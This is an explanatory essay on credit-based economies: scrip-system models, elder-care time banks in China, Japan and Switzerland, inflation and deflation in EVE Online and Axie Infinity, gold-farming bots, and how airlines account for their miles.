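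**A balance cap** can greatly reduce the share of members who have no credits. In the example with 2.5 credits a head, 17 per cent of members hold none. With a cap of three, the same formula gives about 3 per cent, because other members now hold the credits that some were saving. However, about 65 per cent of members are then at the cap and cannot usefully work, which would be a serious problem in a small group. The others would find work so easily that they might lower their own thresholds below three, which would move the group closer to a crash. A cap also stops people saving for a long illness.

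**Credit lines** address the reason most people save. A couple who can borrow ten coupons for a busy month do not need to save ten in advance. The issuer has to set a limit, check identities and write off some debts, and it should issue fewer credits than it would without loans. For a scheme that people depend on, credit lines are probably the best first step, because they reduce hoarding without penalizing people who save as a precaution.

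**The issuer has to adjust the supply to the membership**, whatever else it does, because what matters is the number of credits per member. If a group of 100 with 400 credits grows to 200 and the newcomers start with none, the average falls from four credits to two. The issuer could give newcomers credits, but people might then leave and rejoin to collect them again. Kash and colleagues prefer to change the price. If an evening's babysitting costs half as many credits, each credit buys twice as much.

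This is painless while the group is growing, since everyone's savings buy more. If the group shrinks, the issuer has to raise prices, which devalues the credits. Members who expect this may also put off working until the pay goes up. A babysitting club could tolerate that, but it would be much harder on people who had saved credits for next winter's heating.

To choose the right supply, an issuer must know roughly how many credits members accumulate before they stop working, and it can learn this from their balances. Kash and colleagues give an example in which one type of member finds the work three times as burdensome as the other. That type stops working at 13 credits and the other at 20, and a chart of how many members hold each balance shows a clear break at 13. The issuer can then adjust the supply in small steps.

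It can also change who gets the work. *Blind Dynamic Resource Allocation in Closed Networks via Mirror Backpressure* (2019) divides the design of a credit system into two decisions: whether a member who is running low may still ask for help, and who should provide it. One proposed use is kidney exchange, where hospitals would earn points by submitting pairs of donors and patients and lose points by carrying out transplants. Later research that Kash and colleagues cite found that groups do better when the work goes to volunteers with low balances. A time bank coordinator could do this today by first calling the members who are short of hours. But members who expect to be offered work first when they run low have less reason to save, which again makes a crash more likely.

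### Where the model stops applying

A crash is possible in the model because its one service has a fixed price. If parents could offer two coupons for a half-hour that used to cost one, a glut would cause inflation and people would keep babysitting. Kash and colleagues agree, but they warn that letting prices vary brings speculation, booms and busts, and haggling. When only a few members can do a job, they can also agree among themselves to charge more. As a compromise, Kash and colleagues suggest a fixed price that the issuer revises from time to time. They regard a crash as a strong signal that the price needs adjusting, not as something to fear. That is reasonable for file sharing, where a crash does little harm, but not for a currency that people need to buy food.

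Other designs drop the fixed price. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes a "karma economy" in which people bid tokens for scarce resources, the highest bidders win, and the system redistributes their payments so that the average balance stays constant. America's food banks recycle their shares in a similar way. Bidding prevents a glut of tokens, but it only determines who receives a resource and does not by itself give anybody a reason to produce one.

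The model also treats an unmet request as a small loss. In the example with four credits a head, about 2 per cent of requests fail because the member has no credits. If the request were for the monthly rent, that would mean one missed payment every four years, or two a year at 2.5 credits a head. These figures overstate the risk for regular bills, because people can plan for rent, while requests in the model arrive at random. They are more realistic for illness and urgent repairs, and a household that lived on credits would need a larger reserve or a reliable loan. Kash and colleagues left it to future research to test their predictions on a working credit system.

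Credits in the model buy only other members' work. If members could also exchange them for dollars or spend them on machine-made goods, credits would be worth earning even when nobody needed a babysitter, so people would keep working at balances where the model's members stop. Free goods and services would have the opposite effect. Kash and colleagues show that if an outside source meets some requests for free, members are better off at first, but they spend their credits more slowly and so have less reason to earn new ones. If half of all requests were free, a given reserve would last twice as long. Whether automation made people more or less willing to work for credits would depend a good deal on whether the issuer charged credits for what the machines produced or gave it away.

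## Can an hour of care banked today be repaid decades later?

Some time banks let people look after older neighbours now and claim the same number of hours of care in their own old age. Members of an ordinary time bank can spend a credit the week after they earn it, but members of these schemes may have to wait decades.

In October 2026 a second-year university student in Nanjing, in eastern China, taught an 82-year-old woman to make a video call to her daughter. Legal Daily's *“时间银行”亟须法治为跨期信用托底* calls the student Jiang Xinlei, a pseudonym. The visit brought Jiang's time-bank balance to 86 hours. She cannot spend them on herself until she turns 60, in nearly 40 years, unless she becomes disabled first.

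### How Nanjing's scheme works

The city launched its time bank in 2019 and renamed it a "mutual-aid time platform" in 2023. A volunteer registers, passes an online test and picks requests from a city app. The 38 kinds of help include bringing people meals, going with them to hospital and teaching them to use a phone. Each hour earns one credit. Volunteers can spend their credits from the age of 60, or earlier if they can no longer look after themselves. They can also transfer credits to parents and other close relatives.

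Many of the people who need help today were already old when the scheme began and never had a chance to earn credits, so the city grants hours to some of them. Nanjing Municipal Government's *市政府办公厅关于进一步完善我市养老服务“时间银行”体系建设的通知* (2022) required officials to check who qualified for these grants and to spot-check whether visits had taken place. Officials also had to take back credits for any that had not, and freeze or close the accounts of people who faked visits.

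Nanjing Daily's *南京市注册志愿者9.4万人，存储服务时间92万小时* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the platform had 94,000 registered volunteers, who had completed 1.47 million orders and stored 920,000 hours, an average of 9.8 hours each. If a frail person needs four hours of help a week, the average balance would last about two and a half weeks. Some volunteers do far more. Xia Guoying, who is 81 and could be drawing on her credits, had given 375 hours since 2020.

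The city could easily afford to honour these hours today. Nanjing's care insurance pays 50 yuan for an hour of care at home under the Nanjing Healthcare Security Bureau's *关于调整长期护理保险有关政策的通知* (2024). At that price, all the stored hours are worth 46 million yuan, or about 490 yuan per volunteer. Care will probably cost much more when Jiang is 60, and the total would grow quickly if people saved on a larger scale. One Nanjing neighbourhood has had its own time bank since 2014, and People's Daily (2022) reported that its 7,666 account holders had saved about 420,000 hours, an average of 55 each. One had held more than 3,000 hours, enough for 14 years of help at four hours a week, before she traded some for groceries.

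### Why this resembles an unfunded pension

In a funded pension, a worker's contributions buy shares and bonds, which the fund can sell when the worker retires. In an unfunded pension, the government spends this year's contributions on this year's pensioners, and today's workers rely on later workers to do the same for them. Care credits are also unfunded, because care can't be stored. The time bank kept only a record of Jiang's two-hour visit. The Shanghai Civil Affairs Bureau's *上海市民政局关于本市推行“养老服务时间银行”项目的通知* (2021) calls the city's scheme a "transfer between generations". As in a new unfunded pension, the first people to benefit have contributed little or nothing.

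Suppose everybody volunteers for two hours a week for ten years, and later draws four hours a week for five years. Both come to 1,040 hours, so every account balances. If all generations are the same size, there are always two volunteers for each claimant, which is exactly enough. A town might have 300 volunteers giving 600 hours a week to 150 claimants.

Now suppose the younger generation is a third smaller. The town has 200 volunteers, who give 400 hours a week, but its 150 claimants are still owed 600. The claimants gave every hour the scheme asked of them, but it cannot repay them in full. The issuer can respond in several ways.

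| Response | Result each week |
|---|---|
| Share the shortage equally | Each claimant gets 2 hours 40 minutes instead of 4 hours |
| Serve claimants in order | 100 claimants get 4 hours and 50 get nothing |
| Ask more of volunteers | Each volunteer gives 3 hours instead of 2 |
| Buy the missing hours | The issuer pays for 200 hours, which would cost 10,000 yuan at Nanjing's insurance rate |

More generally, if each generation is 1 + *n* times the size of the one before, people get back an average of 1 + *n* hours of care for each hour they give. In the example, *n* is minus one-third, so they get back 40 minutes for each hour.

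A shrinking population is a bigger problem for a time bank than for a pension paid in money. If each worker produces more, a smaller workforce can support the same pensions without paying a higher share of its income. But an hour of company takes an hour however productive the rest of the economy becomes. Teruko Mizushima, the founder of the Osaka time bank, said that "there is no inflation in our labour" (quoted in Hayashi, 2012, *Japan's Fureai Kippu Time-banking in Elderly Care*). This is true in that a credit always stands for one hour, but when helpers are scarce, claimants have to wait or go without.

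China had more than 320 million people aged 60 or over at the end of 2025, and Xinhua's *China sets mutual-aid eldercare services target amid aging population* (2026) projects over 400 million within a decade. This growth may help the time banks at first, because healthy people in their sixties are the volunteers they most want. The banks will come under strain later, when those volunteers are in their eighties and the generations behind them are smaller.

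### Who has to honour a Chinese care credit?

Nanjing has a dedicated fund for its scheme. The 2022 notice requires the city to keep topping it up from the budget, and the city's charity federation manages it and raises donations. When volunteers are short, the money can buy hours of care, provided that later city governments keep paying in. Nanjing also insures volunteers and the people they help. Volunteers who close their accounts can receive a one-off payment at a set rate.

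The national government has encouraged such schemes without underwriting them. In *关于推进互助性养老服务发展的意见* (March 2026), the Ministry of Civil Affairs and ten other bodies asked areas with the means to set up unified systems for recording hours. They encouraged platforms on which people could earn credits in one region and spend them in another, and suggested letting volunteers transfer hours to close relatives. Governments, village collectives, families and donors would share the costs. The guidance does not guarantee that anybody will honour hours already stored.

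Lawyers told Legal Daily in November 2026 that this was a serious gap. Lu Dingliang, a Beijing lawyer, wants local law to settle whether a credit is a debt, a voucher or only a record of volunteering. If the platform closed, Jiang could demand payment of a debt but might be owed nothing for a record of volunteering. Lu also wants civil affairs departments to set money aside to redeem credits if a platform stops operating.

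Lu's other criticisms apply less to Nanjing, which has citywide rules, than to other schemes in China. In many places each community decides what an hour is worth, and people who move away may lose their credits. Rules also differ between large cities. Under the Shanghai Civil Affairs Bureau's *上海市“沪助养老时光汇”项目管理办法* (2025), volunteers can redeem their hours from the age of 65 instead of 60, and the bureau does not expect redemption to work across the whole city until 2028. Nanjing is using a blockchain to record hours and exploring redemption in other regions. The blockchain record could prove that Jiang earned her 86 hours, but a new city would still have to find someone to provide that much care in return.

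Lu also questions whether an hour spent chatting should earn the same credit as an hour spent caring for a disabled person, since equal credit gives volunteers an incentive to choose the chat. Lu would give more credit for work that is harder or needs more skill. Nanjing's care insurance already has a similar rule for disabled children under seven, whose families can exchange three hours of ordinary care for one hour of professional rehabilitation. Weighted credits should attract more people to the harder work, but the issuer has to set a rate for each task and justify it for decades.

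The law limits how far issuers can go in making credits secure. Lu warns that time banks must not promise volunteers a cash return or turn into disguised employment. Nanjing pays volunteers when they close their accounts, which gives them some protection, but the closer that payment comes to an hourly rate, the more the credits look like deferred wages.

### What happened in Japan

Japan has the longest experience with care credits, through schemes known as *fureai kippu*, or "tickets for a caring relationship". In Mizushima's time bank, members could buy help only with credits. Frail people who could not earn any relied on credits given by relatives or headquarters, and when those ran out, the help stopped. Membership reached 4,000 in 1992, but by 2003 only a few hundred people were still trading, and they exchanged 1,234 hours that year. Hayashi thinks the main cause of the decline was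 Mizushima's death in 1996, but considers the ban on money perhaps equally important.

Most later schemes combined credits with money. They grew out of mutual-help groups in which the person receiving care paid a small fee and the volunteer received a token payment, often below the minimum wage. The fees let people without credits get help, helped cover running costs, and spared older people the embarrassment of taking something for nothing. In the mid-1990s about 70,000 volunteers in such groups gave four million hours a year to 54,000 frail members, or about 57 hours a year per volunteer and a little under an hour and a half a week for each person helped. Some schemes also let volunteers send credits to another branch for a relative's care there, according to MoPAct's *Innovation*, a case study from a European research project on ageing.

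There are no national figures for how many hours Japanese volunteers have earned or redeemed, so nobody can calculate how often the promise of repayment was kept. Many volunteers may never have tried to redeem their hours. Monneta, a website about alternative currencies, cites studies in which only 9 per cent of volunteers said their main reason for helping was to save for their own old age, and most did not intend to redeem their credits. Unredeemed credits make the promise easier to keep, but an issuer would be unwise to count on them, since a healthy volunteer who doesn't plan to redeem credits at 60 may decide to do so at 85.

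These answers also suggest that the promise of care decades later is a weak incentive. Jiang signed up because her university counts volunteering towards her degree. Nanjing also offers volunteers immediate rewards, including free entry to museums and parks and extra points in applications for permanent residence in the city. In September 2026, the Indian state of Kerala announced a plan that follows the Swiss model but would also favour student volunteers when they apply for courses and jobs, according to Manorama News (2026).

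### St Gallen's public guarantee

The Swiss city of St Gallen has gone furthest in guaranteeing its credits. Since 2014 a foundation set up by the city and local charities has given people of about 60 and over a credit for each hour they spend visiting older residents, helping them around the house or doing their paperwork. Volunteers can save at most 750 hours, enough for about three and a half years of help at four hours a week (Trageser, Angst and colleagues, 2017, *Evaluation des St.Galler Zeitvorsorgemodells*). The city is liable if they cannot redeem their hours because there are too few helpers or the scheme fails. Its guarantee rises over twenty years to a maximum of 3.4 million Swiss francs.

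The guarantee transfers the risk from volunteers to taxpayers. In the shrinking town example, the city would have to pay for the 200 missing hours. There would be fewer taxpayers as well as fewer volunteers, but taxpayers' incomes can grow, and the city can offer higher pay to attract carers. The cap also limits how much the city can owe any one person.

The scheme is small, and it costs money to run even though the volunteers are unpaid. At the end of 2016 it had 119 volunteers and 81 regular recipients. Katja Meierhans, a city official on the foundation's board, reported 9,666 hours of help in 2017. The city was providing 150,000 francs a year for running costs, so each hour cost it about 15.50 francs, not counting any cost of redeeming the credits. St Gallen made the scheme a regular city service in 2018, and the foundation was still operating in 2024, when it advertised for a new director.

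Trageser and colleagues reported that three-quarters of the people who received help said they felt less lonely and had a better quality of life. But the volunteers delivered the questionnaires and helped fill them in where necessary, which would have made it awkward to complain, and there was no comparison group. Trageser and colleagues also concluded that the scheme probably delays some moves into care homes, but inferred this from interviews and survey answers, not from admission records.

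The evaluation came too early to test repayment. Almost all the volunteers were between 61 and 80 and still healthy, while the first recipients had no credits and received their hours as a gift. Trageser and colleagues suspect that most volunteers would have joined without the guarantee, although they spoke to only 15 of them. KISS, a separate Swiss network of cooperatives, offers no guarantee and relies on the goodwill of future generations. It had still grown to eight cooperatives by early 2017, and the first, in Lucerne, had 250 members, some of them inactive.

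### What care robots would change

Robots could help fewer volunteers honor the town's care credits, much as rising productivity helps fewer workers support pensions. If machines took over a third of the work in the shrinking town, its 200 volunteers could supply the remaining 400 hours and every claimant would get the full amount of help. A robot that lifted patients would also let older and weaker volunteers take on jobs they cannot do today.

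If robots became cheap enough, however, the credits might be worth little. If, by the time Jiang is 60, a public service gave every old person a machine that cooks, cleans and fetches medicine, neighbours who never volunteered would get the same help as she did. Her 86 hours would be useful only for whatever the machine could not provide.

Public services can have this effect even without robots. Monneta attributes the decline of Japan's care credits in the 2000s to the growth of state-supported care. The same may happen in China, which issued guidelines in March 2026 for a nationwide system of long-term care insurance. Insured people can get help whether or not they have ever volunteered. Xinhua's *China to establish nationwide long-term care insurance system* (2026) reports that nearly 310 million people have enrolled since pilots began in 2016.

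Human company would probably stay scarce the longest after automation, and it is much of what volunteers in Nanjing and St Gallen provide. An issuer short of volunteers would be tempted to redeem credits with an hour of a machine's time instead. Someone who had spent years visiting lonely people might reasonably expect a person in return, but she could insist on one only if the rules had promised it when she earned the credits.

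## What causes inflation and deflation in game economies?

A game publisher can create goods as easily as currency, while an issuer of care credits cannot create hours of people's time. Some publishers also release detailed figures on what players earn, make and spend, so games give unusually clear evidence of how the amount of currency affects what each unit buys. Most players earn game currency for fun, but many people in the Philippines and elsewhere tried to live on what they earned in the game Axie Infinity.

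### How currency enters and leaves a game

When a player kills a monster or completes a mission, the game creates new coins and adds them to her account, so the reward is called a faucet. If she pays the game to repair her armour, or pays a tax on a sale, those coins disappear, so repairs and taxes are called sinks. Buying a sword from another player only moves coins between accounts. If the sword later breaks beyond repair, the game loses goods but no currency.

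Two equations describe the result:

credit supply at the end = credit supply at the start + faucets − sinks

credit supply × velocity = average price × quantity of goods traded

Both sides of the second equation measure total spending, since velocity is how often players spend the average credit. The equation is always true, so it cannot show which of the four quantities caused the others to change, but it rules out some explanations.

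Suppose a game has 1,000 credits in circulation, and each month its faucets add 60 and its sinks remove 40. After a year there are 1,240 credits, an increase of 24 per cent. The effect on prices depends on the other two quantities.

| Goods traded | Velocity | Average price after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Up 24% |
| Up 60% | Unchanged | Down 22.5% |
| Up 60% | Down 10% | Down 30% |

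In the second row, there are 1.6 times as many goods but only 1.24 times as many credits, so prices fall to 0.775 times their earlier level (1.24 ÷ 1.6). Prices can therefore fall even when an issuer creates more credits every month.

Whether the supply stops growing also depends on the kind of sink. If the 40 credits a month are fixed fees, the supply grows by 20 a month forever. If they come from a 4 per cent tax on spending, and players spend each credit once a month on average, the tax removes more as the supply grows. At 1,500 credits it removes 60 a month, as many as players earn, and the supply stops growing. Percentage taxes are therefore safer for an issuer that can't predict how much people will earn.

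### EVE Online: more currency and lower prices

EVE Online is a space game that the Icelandic company Fenris Creations (until recently CCP Games) has run since 2003. Players mine ore, refine it into minerals and build ships and weapons, which they sell to each other for a currency called ISK. Clarkson (2026) reported for the BBC in *How a virtual space battle lost gamers £400,000* that some players spend up to 35 hours a week on this in addition to their jobs, although the company forbids them to turn ISK into cash.

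In February 2026, minerals cost about 52 per cent less than a year earlier, ships 21 per cent less, and modules (the equipment players fit to ships) 13 per cent less, according to EVE Online's *Monthly Economic Report* (2026). Velocity was also falling, although EVE had plenty of currency. The Capitol Hill babysitting co-op had a similar slowdown in its first crisis, when couples had too few coupons and held on to them.

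The company's own chart obscured this by showing a 4 per cent fall in the supply in November 2025, to 2,379 trillion ISK, in a month when a popular expansion had brought players back. The Nosy Gamer (2025), a blog about the game, checked the data file published with the chart and found that the supply had risen by 5.5 per cent, to 2,614.5 trillion ISK. The chart had repeated the end-of-August figure for three months in a row. On the corrected figures, the supply was 7.5 per cent larger than a year before.

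Most of that month's growth came from returning players, not faucets. The company counts only the ISK of active players, so the supply shrinks when people quit and grows when they return. In November the supply rose by about 136 trillion ISK. Returning players brought 112 trillion of that, and faucets exceeded sinks by only about 24 trillion. For a game, the first equation needs another term for the currency that arrives with players minus the currency that leaves with them, which the company calls the "Active ISK Delta".

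This term is usually negative, and it is large. The Nosy Gamer's *EVE Online's December 2025 Monthly Economic Report* (2026) calculates that departures during 2025 removed 12.3 per cent of the ISK that existed at the start of the year. In most earlier years, they removed about twice as much. Since the supply grew anyway, faucets must have exceeded sinks by about a fifth of the total supply. EVE's currency is stable partly because players keep quitting, which takes their savings out of circulation.

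#### How mining lowers prices

In the year to November 2025, players' spending rose by 15 per cent, twice as fast as the currency supply, so velocity rose by about 7 per cent. With more currency being spent faster, average prices could fall only if players bought more goods. They did so largely because of changes the company made to the game's asteroids.

A 2024 expansion redesigned mining in "null sec", the lawless outer regions that players govern themselves. CCP Okami, the game's design director, explained in *Equinox Mining Balance, Philosophy and Learnings* (2025) that collecting ore took more effort after the change, so many miners switched to hunting computer-controlled pirates for bounties. One of the designers compared the old mining sites to $100 in twenty-dollar bills and the new ones to $200 in ones and fives scattered over the floor.

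That switch pushed mineral prices up in two ways. Bounties are a faucet, so a player who hunts pirates creates ISK, and the ore she would have mined stays in the asteroid. By October 2024 the mineral price index had reached a record 287, according to EVE Online's *Monthly Economic Report* (2024).

In March 2025 the company put more ore into fewer, larger asteroids. It also added a new class of site holding almost four times as much ore as the best existing one, according to The Nosy Gamer's *Revenant Major Update Patch Notes* (2025). Players went back to mining. Bounty payments dipped that month and market taxes removed more ISK, according to EVE Online's *Monthly Economic Report* (2025). EVE Online's next report shows that minerals were 6.9 per cent cheaper in April than in March, ships 2.7 per cent and modules 1.6 per cent. Another expansion in November brought in more miners still.

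A miner adds ore to the game but no currency. When she sells the ore, the buyer's ISK moves to her account, minus a tax that removes a little ISK from the game. Meanwhile, other players can earn bounties, which add ISK. The supplies of currency and minerals can therefore both grow, and mineral prices fall if the supply of minerals grows faster than players' spending on them.

The fall in the value of ore mined in the company's statistics for February 2026 doesn't necessarily contradict this, because value is price times volume. If miners dig up the same amount of ore at half the price, its value halves. A player commenting on EVE Online's *Monthly Economic Report* for November pointed out that the volume of asteroid ore had jumped in the same month that its value fell.

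Velocity is harder to interpret. The Nosy Gamer's *EVE Online's Monthly Economic Report For February 2026* (2026) suggests that it fell because cheaper goods left players needing less ISK, in which case the fall would be a result of low prices, not their cause. The company's counting method may also contribute. According to a member of the players' elected council, an account's ISK stays in the supply for 90 days after its owner last logs in, so when people leave after a holiday event, their idle savings reduce measured velocity for up to three months. Between January and February, the average number of players online fell by 6.4 per cent but daily spending rose by 2.3 per cent, so the players who stayed do not seem to have been hoarding ISK.

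#### Who gains when prices fall

Falling prices helped some players and hurt others. A pirate hunter who earned the same ISK as a year earlier could buy about 27 per cent more ships. A miner who mined the same amount of ore received roughly half as much ISK for it, so she could buy about 39 per cent fewer ships even at the lower prices. Anyone paid in credits for making something that suddenly becomes abundant is in the miner's position, while a carer paid a fixed number of credits an hour would gain, like the pirate hunter, as machines made other goods cheaper.

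Later reports also suggest that EVE's prices depend more on the supply of goods than on the amount of currency, at least from month to month. In March 2026 faucets rose by 17 per cent, but EVE Online's report shows that every price index kept falling. In April, when two big battles destroyed many ships and players mined less, EVE Online's mineral index rose by 9 per cent even though faucets had dropped back. The Ancient Gaming Noob's *Friday Bullet Points on Saturday About EVE Online* (2026) notes that by October 2026 minerals were stable and modules were getting more expensive.

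### Axie Infinity: living on game earnings

The Vietnamese studio Sky Mavis launched Axie Infinity in 2018, a game in which players sent teams of three cartoon creatures, called Axies, into battle. Each Axie was a token on a blockchain, so its owner could sell it for real money. Players earned another token, Smooth Love Potion (SLP), by winning battles and completing daily tasks. Unlike EVE's players, they could sell their earnings for cash on cryptocurrency exchanges and use it to pay rent.

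The faucet had no overall limit, since every additional player could earn SLP every day. The main sink was breeding, which used up SLP and a second token, AXS, to produce a new Axie from two existing ones. Each Axie could breed at most seven times, and the price in SLP rose each time.

People bred Axies mainly to sell them, and the most reliable buyers were newcomers, who could not play without a team. The sink therefore depended on recruiting new players. Suppose, in round numbers, that each player earned 100 SLP a day and that breeding one Axie used up 1,000. Breeding a newcomer's team of three would then use up 3,000 SLP, as much as one existing player earned in 30 days. To keep the supply of SLP constant, the number of players would have had to grow by a thirtieth every day, or about 2.7-fold every month, which no game can sustain for long.

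For a while, growth was fast enough. The pandemic had put many Filipinos out of work, and the Philippines came to have more players than any other country. At the height of the boom in 2021, a starting team could cost $1,000 or more, and few Filipino players could afford one. Investors known as managers lent teams to players called "scholars" and commonly kept 30 per cent or more of the scholars' earnings.

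The minimum wage in Metro Manila was then 537 pesos a day, or about $11. The table shows roughly what a scholar would have made from 100 SLP a day at different times, after a manager took 30 per cent.

| Date | Price of one SLP | Value of 100 SLP | Scholar's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July 2021 | About 35 cents | $35 | $24.50 |
| November 2021 | About 6 cents | $6 | $4.20 |
| Start of February 2022 | About 1 cent | $1 | $0.70 |

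In July a scholar could earn more than twice the minimum wage, often in a few hours instead of a full working day. By November the same play earned well under half the minimum wage. Players who had bought their own teams kept all their earnings but had to recover the purchase price. A $1,000 team took about a month to pay for itself at July's SLP price, and would have taken five and a half months at November's if SLP had not fallen further.

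The number of daily players kept rising until November, when it peaked at about 2.7 million, although the price of SLP had been falling since July. A growing number of players is not enough to support the price, because demand from new players has to keep up with all the SLP that existing players earn. When recruitment slowed, breeders had fewer customers and used up less SLP, while millions of people were still earning it and selling it to pay their bills.

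Sky Mavis reduced rewards in August 2021. In February 2022 it stopped paying SLP for daily tasks and for playing alone, and warned that the economy might otherwise collapse permanently. SLP's price recovered briefly and then fell below one cent. The cut was probably right economically, but it reduced the income of people who had done nothing to cause the glut.

In March 2022, hackers stole more than $600 million in cryptocurrency from the system that connected the game to other blockchains. The theft did not cause the collapse in earnings, because SLP had already lost about 97 per cent of its value by early February.

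Defenders of the design argued, reasonably, that the game could have paid its players if enough others had spent money on it for fun. Ordinary games depend on such spending, and it could have supported SLP's value. But most of Axie's players had come to take money out, and many left when the pay fell. EVE's players, by contrast, put in long hours for a currency they can't cash out. In 2024 Axie Infinity was still running with a small fraction of its former players, and SLP sold for well under a cent.

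When SLP crashed, its price was free to fall, so people could always sell what they earned, but for less and less. Kash and colleagues' model describes a different kind of crash, in which the price is fixed and nobody is willing to work. For somebody trying to live on the income, the two outcomes are not very different.

### Bots and gold farming

Games pay players for effort, much of which is repetitive enough for computer programs, called bots, to do. Gold farmers collect game currency, by hand or with bots, to sell to other players for real money, usually against the publisher's rules.

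Bots that collect rewards from a faucet cause inflation. In the earlier example, faucets exceeded sinks by 20 credits a month, and prices fell by 22.5 per cent over the year. If bots collected another 30 credits a month, the money supply would reach 1,600 credits instead of 1,240, and prices would not fall. A human player with the same earnings could then buy 22.5 per cent less than without the bots.

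Bots that gather goods lower prices instead. A mining bot in EVE makes ore cheaper, which helps shipbuilders but leaves human miners earning less per hour. In both cases the bot earns credits that the publisher meant as a reward for human effort, and so reduces what that effort is worth.

Nobody knows how many bots there are, because publishers can count only the ones they catch. In one week of October 2026, the security team of the shooting game Delta Force banned 222,521 accounts for "economic-security" offences and confiscated gains in another 144,890 cases (Kicevski 2026, *Delta Force Issued 222,521 Economic-Security Account Bans for Oct. 5-11, 2026*). The targets included scripts that registered accounts in bulk, collected supplies and sold them automatically. Two weeks earlier the weekly total had been 151,298. The increase could mean more bots or better detection. Accounts reappear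 quickly, which suggests that a bot's owner loses little from a ban.

EVE Online's *Monthly Ban Report- June 2026* (2026) describes several of the publisher's countermeasures. The publisher suspends most automatically created accounts before they can log in. When it catches one account botting, it bans all of that player's accounts, so the 3,165 accounts reported as banned for automation were not all running bots. It also takes illegally sold currency back from buyers, often leaving them with a negative balance. This makes buying riskier, which reduces the incentive to farm. In October 2026 it removed 3.2 trillion ISK from illegal trades, only about 0.1 per cent of the currency supply a year earlier.

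Players can report suspected bots, but their accuracy varies widely. Of the ten players who filed the most reports in October, the most accurate was right 99 per cent of the time, while another filed 1,103 reports and found 13 bots. The Ancient Gaming Noob points out one reason for the errors: in some ships, drones do the fighting while the ship circles, so a human who is away from the keyboard looks just like a bot. Anyone who issued credits for tasks that machines can do would also face the harder problem of proving that a human did the work.

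A legal alternative can also take business away from gold farmers. EVE's players can buy an item called PLEX from the publisher with real money and sell it to other players for ISK. The buyers can use it to pay for their subscriptions, so they can cover this one real bill with credits they have earned in the game. The trade creates no new ISK, because the currency only moves between players. In January 2026, players spent 175 trillion ISK on enough PLEX for about 76,000 monthly subscriptions, or roughly 2.3 billion ISK each, according to The Nosy Gamer's *A Different Look At EVE Online's Monthly Economic Report For January 2026* (2026).

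Legal sales have not ended the illegal trade. MMOHuts reports in *EVE Online posts February ban numbers* that the publisher permanently banned more than 4,000 accounts in February 2026, mainly for currency trading and automation. The developers of the shooting game Escape from Tarkov banned over 25,000 players between January and March 2026. Of these, 16 per cent were sellers of game currency and goods, and 6 per cent were buyers (Mein-MMO, 2026).

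### What carries over to real economies

The two equations apply to any currency. To avoid inflation, a government that issued contribution credits would have to withdraw some through taxes or charges, or ensure that the supply of goods grew as fast as the credits. Axie's currency depended on new players joining, and credits would need some other backing. Care credits that depend on a larger younger generation have a milder form of the same weakness.

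EVE also shows that an issuer can struggle to manage a currency even with nearly complete records. Its publisher misjudged how miners would react to new asteroids, and then published incorrect figures for the currency supply for three months. CCP Okami says that the effects of a change usually take about three months to become visible, and sometimes six months to settle. He also worries that if the company makes ore yield more minerals, stockpiled ore will become more valuable and may flood the market. Players who hear about such a change in advance hold on to their ore, and people with savings in credits would surely watch a government's announcements just as closely.

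When minerals were scarce in EVE, the publisher relieved the shortage by putting more ore in the asteroids, at almost no cost. No issuer can relieve a shortage of flats or nurses that way. Machines that made food and clothing very cheaply would bring a real economy somewhat closer to EVE's, but land and people's time would remain scarce.

People can also leave a game, which protects them and helps stabilise the currency. Players who dislike EVE's latest rules can cancel their subscriptions, and the ISK they leave behind no longer pushes up prices. Someone who relied on credits for groceries could not leave. If an issuer had faucets and sinks like EVE's but its users stayed, its credit supply would grow by perhaps a fifth every year unless it taxed more or paid out less.

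Finally, a game currency lasts only as long as the publisher supports it. Fenris Creations announced 25 job cuts in Reykjavik on 30 November 2026, weeks after cutting nine others, as The Nosy Gamer's *Fenris Creations Announces A Second Round Of Layoffs In Three Weeks* (2026) reports. Nothing suggests that EVE is about to close, but if it did, all ISK would become worthless. A publisher can also sharply devalue players' savings while its game is thriving. In October 2025, a rule change made rare Counter-Strike knives easier to get, and their prices crashed.

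## What can an issuer do to people who hold its points?

A game publisher can wipe out much of its players' savings by changing one rule, and an airline can do the same to its passengers' miles. Airlines are easier to study because publicly traded ones publish what they receive for miles and how much award travel they still owe. Miles differ from contribution credits, but a passenger who has saved 60,000 miles depends on the airline's later decisions, just as a carer paid in credits would depend on the issuer's.

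### What happens to a mile after an airline sells it

Three-quarters of airline miles now come from spending on co-branded credit cards rather than from flying, Martone (2025) reports in *Staying on Point*, a law review article. A bank or card company issues these cards under an airline's name. When a cardholder buys groceries, the card company buys miles from the airline and gives them to her as a reward.

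Delta's loyalty partners paid it $8.0 billion in 2025 for miles and related benefits, up from $6.9 billion in 2023, and nearly all of it came from American Express. The figures are in *Revenue Recognition*, a note to the accounts that Delta filed in February 2026. (In its results for the year, Delta Air Lines put everything American Express paid it at $8.2 billion, 11 per cent more than in 2024.)

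Delta counts part of this money, mainly the part that pays for the use of its brand, as income as soon as it delivers the miles. The part that pays for future flights goes onto the balance sheet as deferred revenue, which is money received for something the company has yet to provide. Miles that passengers earn by flying go into the same pool. Delta values them by what passengers save when they use miles to buy a ticket, minus an allowance for miles it expects nobody to use.

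| Delta's deferred revenue from miles, $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owed at the start of the year | 7,882 | 8,420 | 8,826 |
| Miles earned | 4,173 | 4,463 | 4,892 |
| Miles redeemed for travel | 3,462 | 3,841 | 4,237 |
| Miles redeemed for other things | 173 | 216 | 219 |
| Owed at the end of the year | 8,420 | 8,826 | 9,262 |

Members earn more each year than they redeem, so the amount Delta owes keeps growing. At the end of 2025 it equalled about two years of redemptions. Delta can use the money interest-free until members claim their flights.

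Some points are never redeemed, which accountants call breakage, and the issuer also books the money it received for them as income. Suppose a card company pays an airline $150 for 10,000 miles. The airline counts $50 as payment for its brand and defers the other $100. It expects members to redeem 8,000 miles, so it books $1.25 of the deferred money as income for every 100 miles they redeem. Once they have redeemed 8,000, it has booked the whole $100, including the money for the 2,000 miles it expects to go unused.

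The airline can book revenue sooner if it raises its estimate of breakage, the miles that members will never use. Suppose it has $100 to book for a batch of miles and expects members to use 8,000 of them. Once they have used 4,000, it has booked $50. If it now expects them to use only 7,000, they have already used four-sevenths of the expected total, so it should have booked $57. It can add the missing $7 to this year's income even though members have used no more miles. Delta warns investors that a change in such assumptions could have a material effect on its revenue.

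Delta says in the note that members have historically redeemed most new miles within two years, though it does not give its breakage rate there. That makes it hard to believe that Delta is among the programmes whose members, according to a 2022 CBS News headline cited by Martone, redeem only 8 per cent of their miles.

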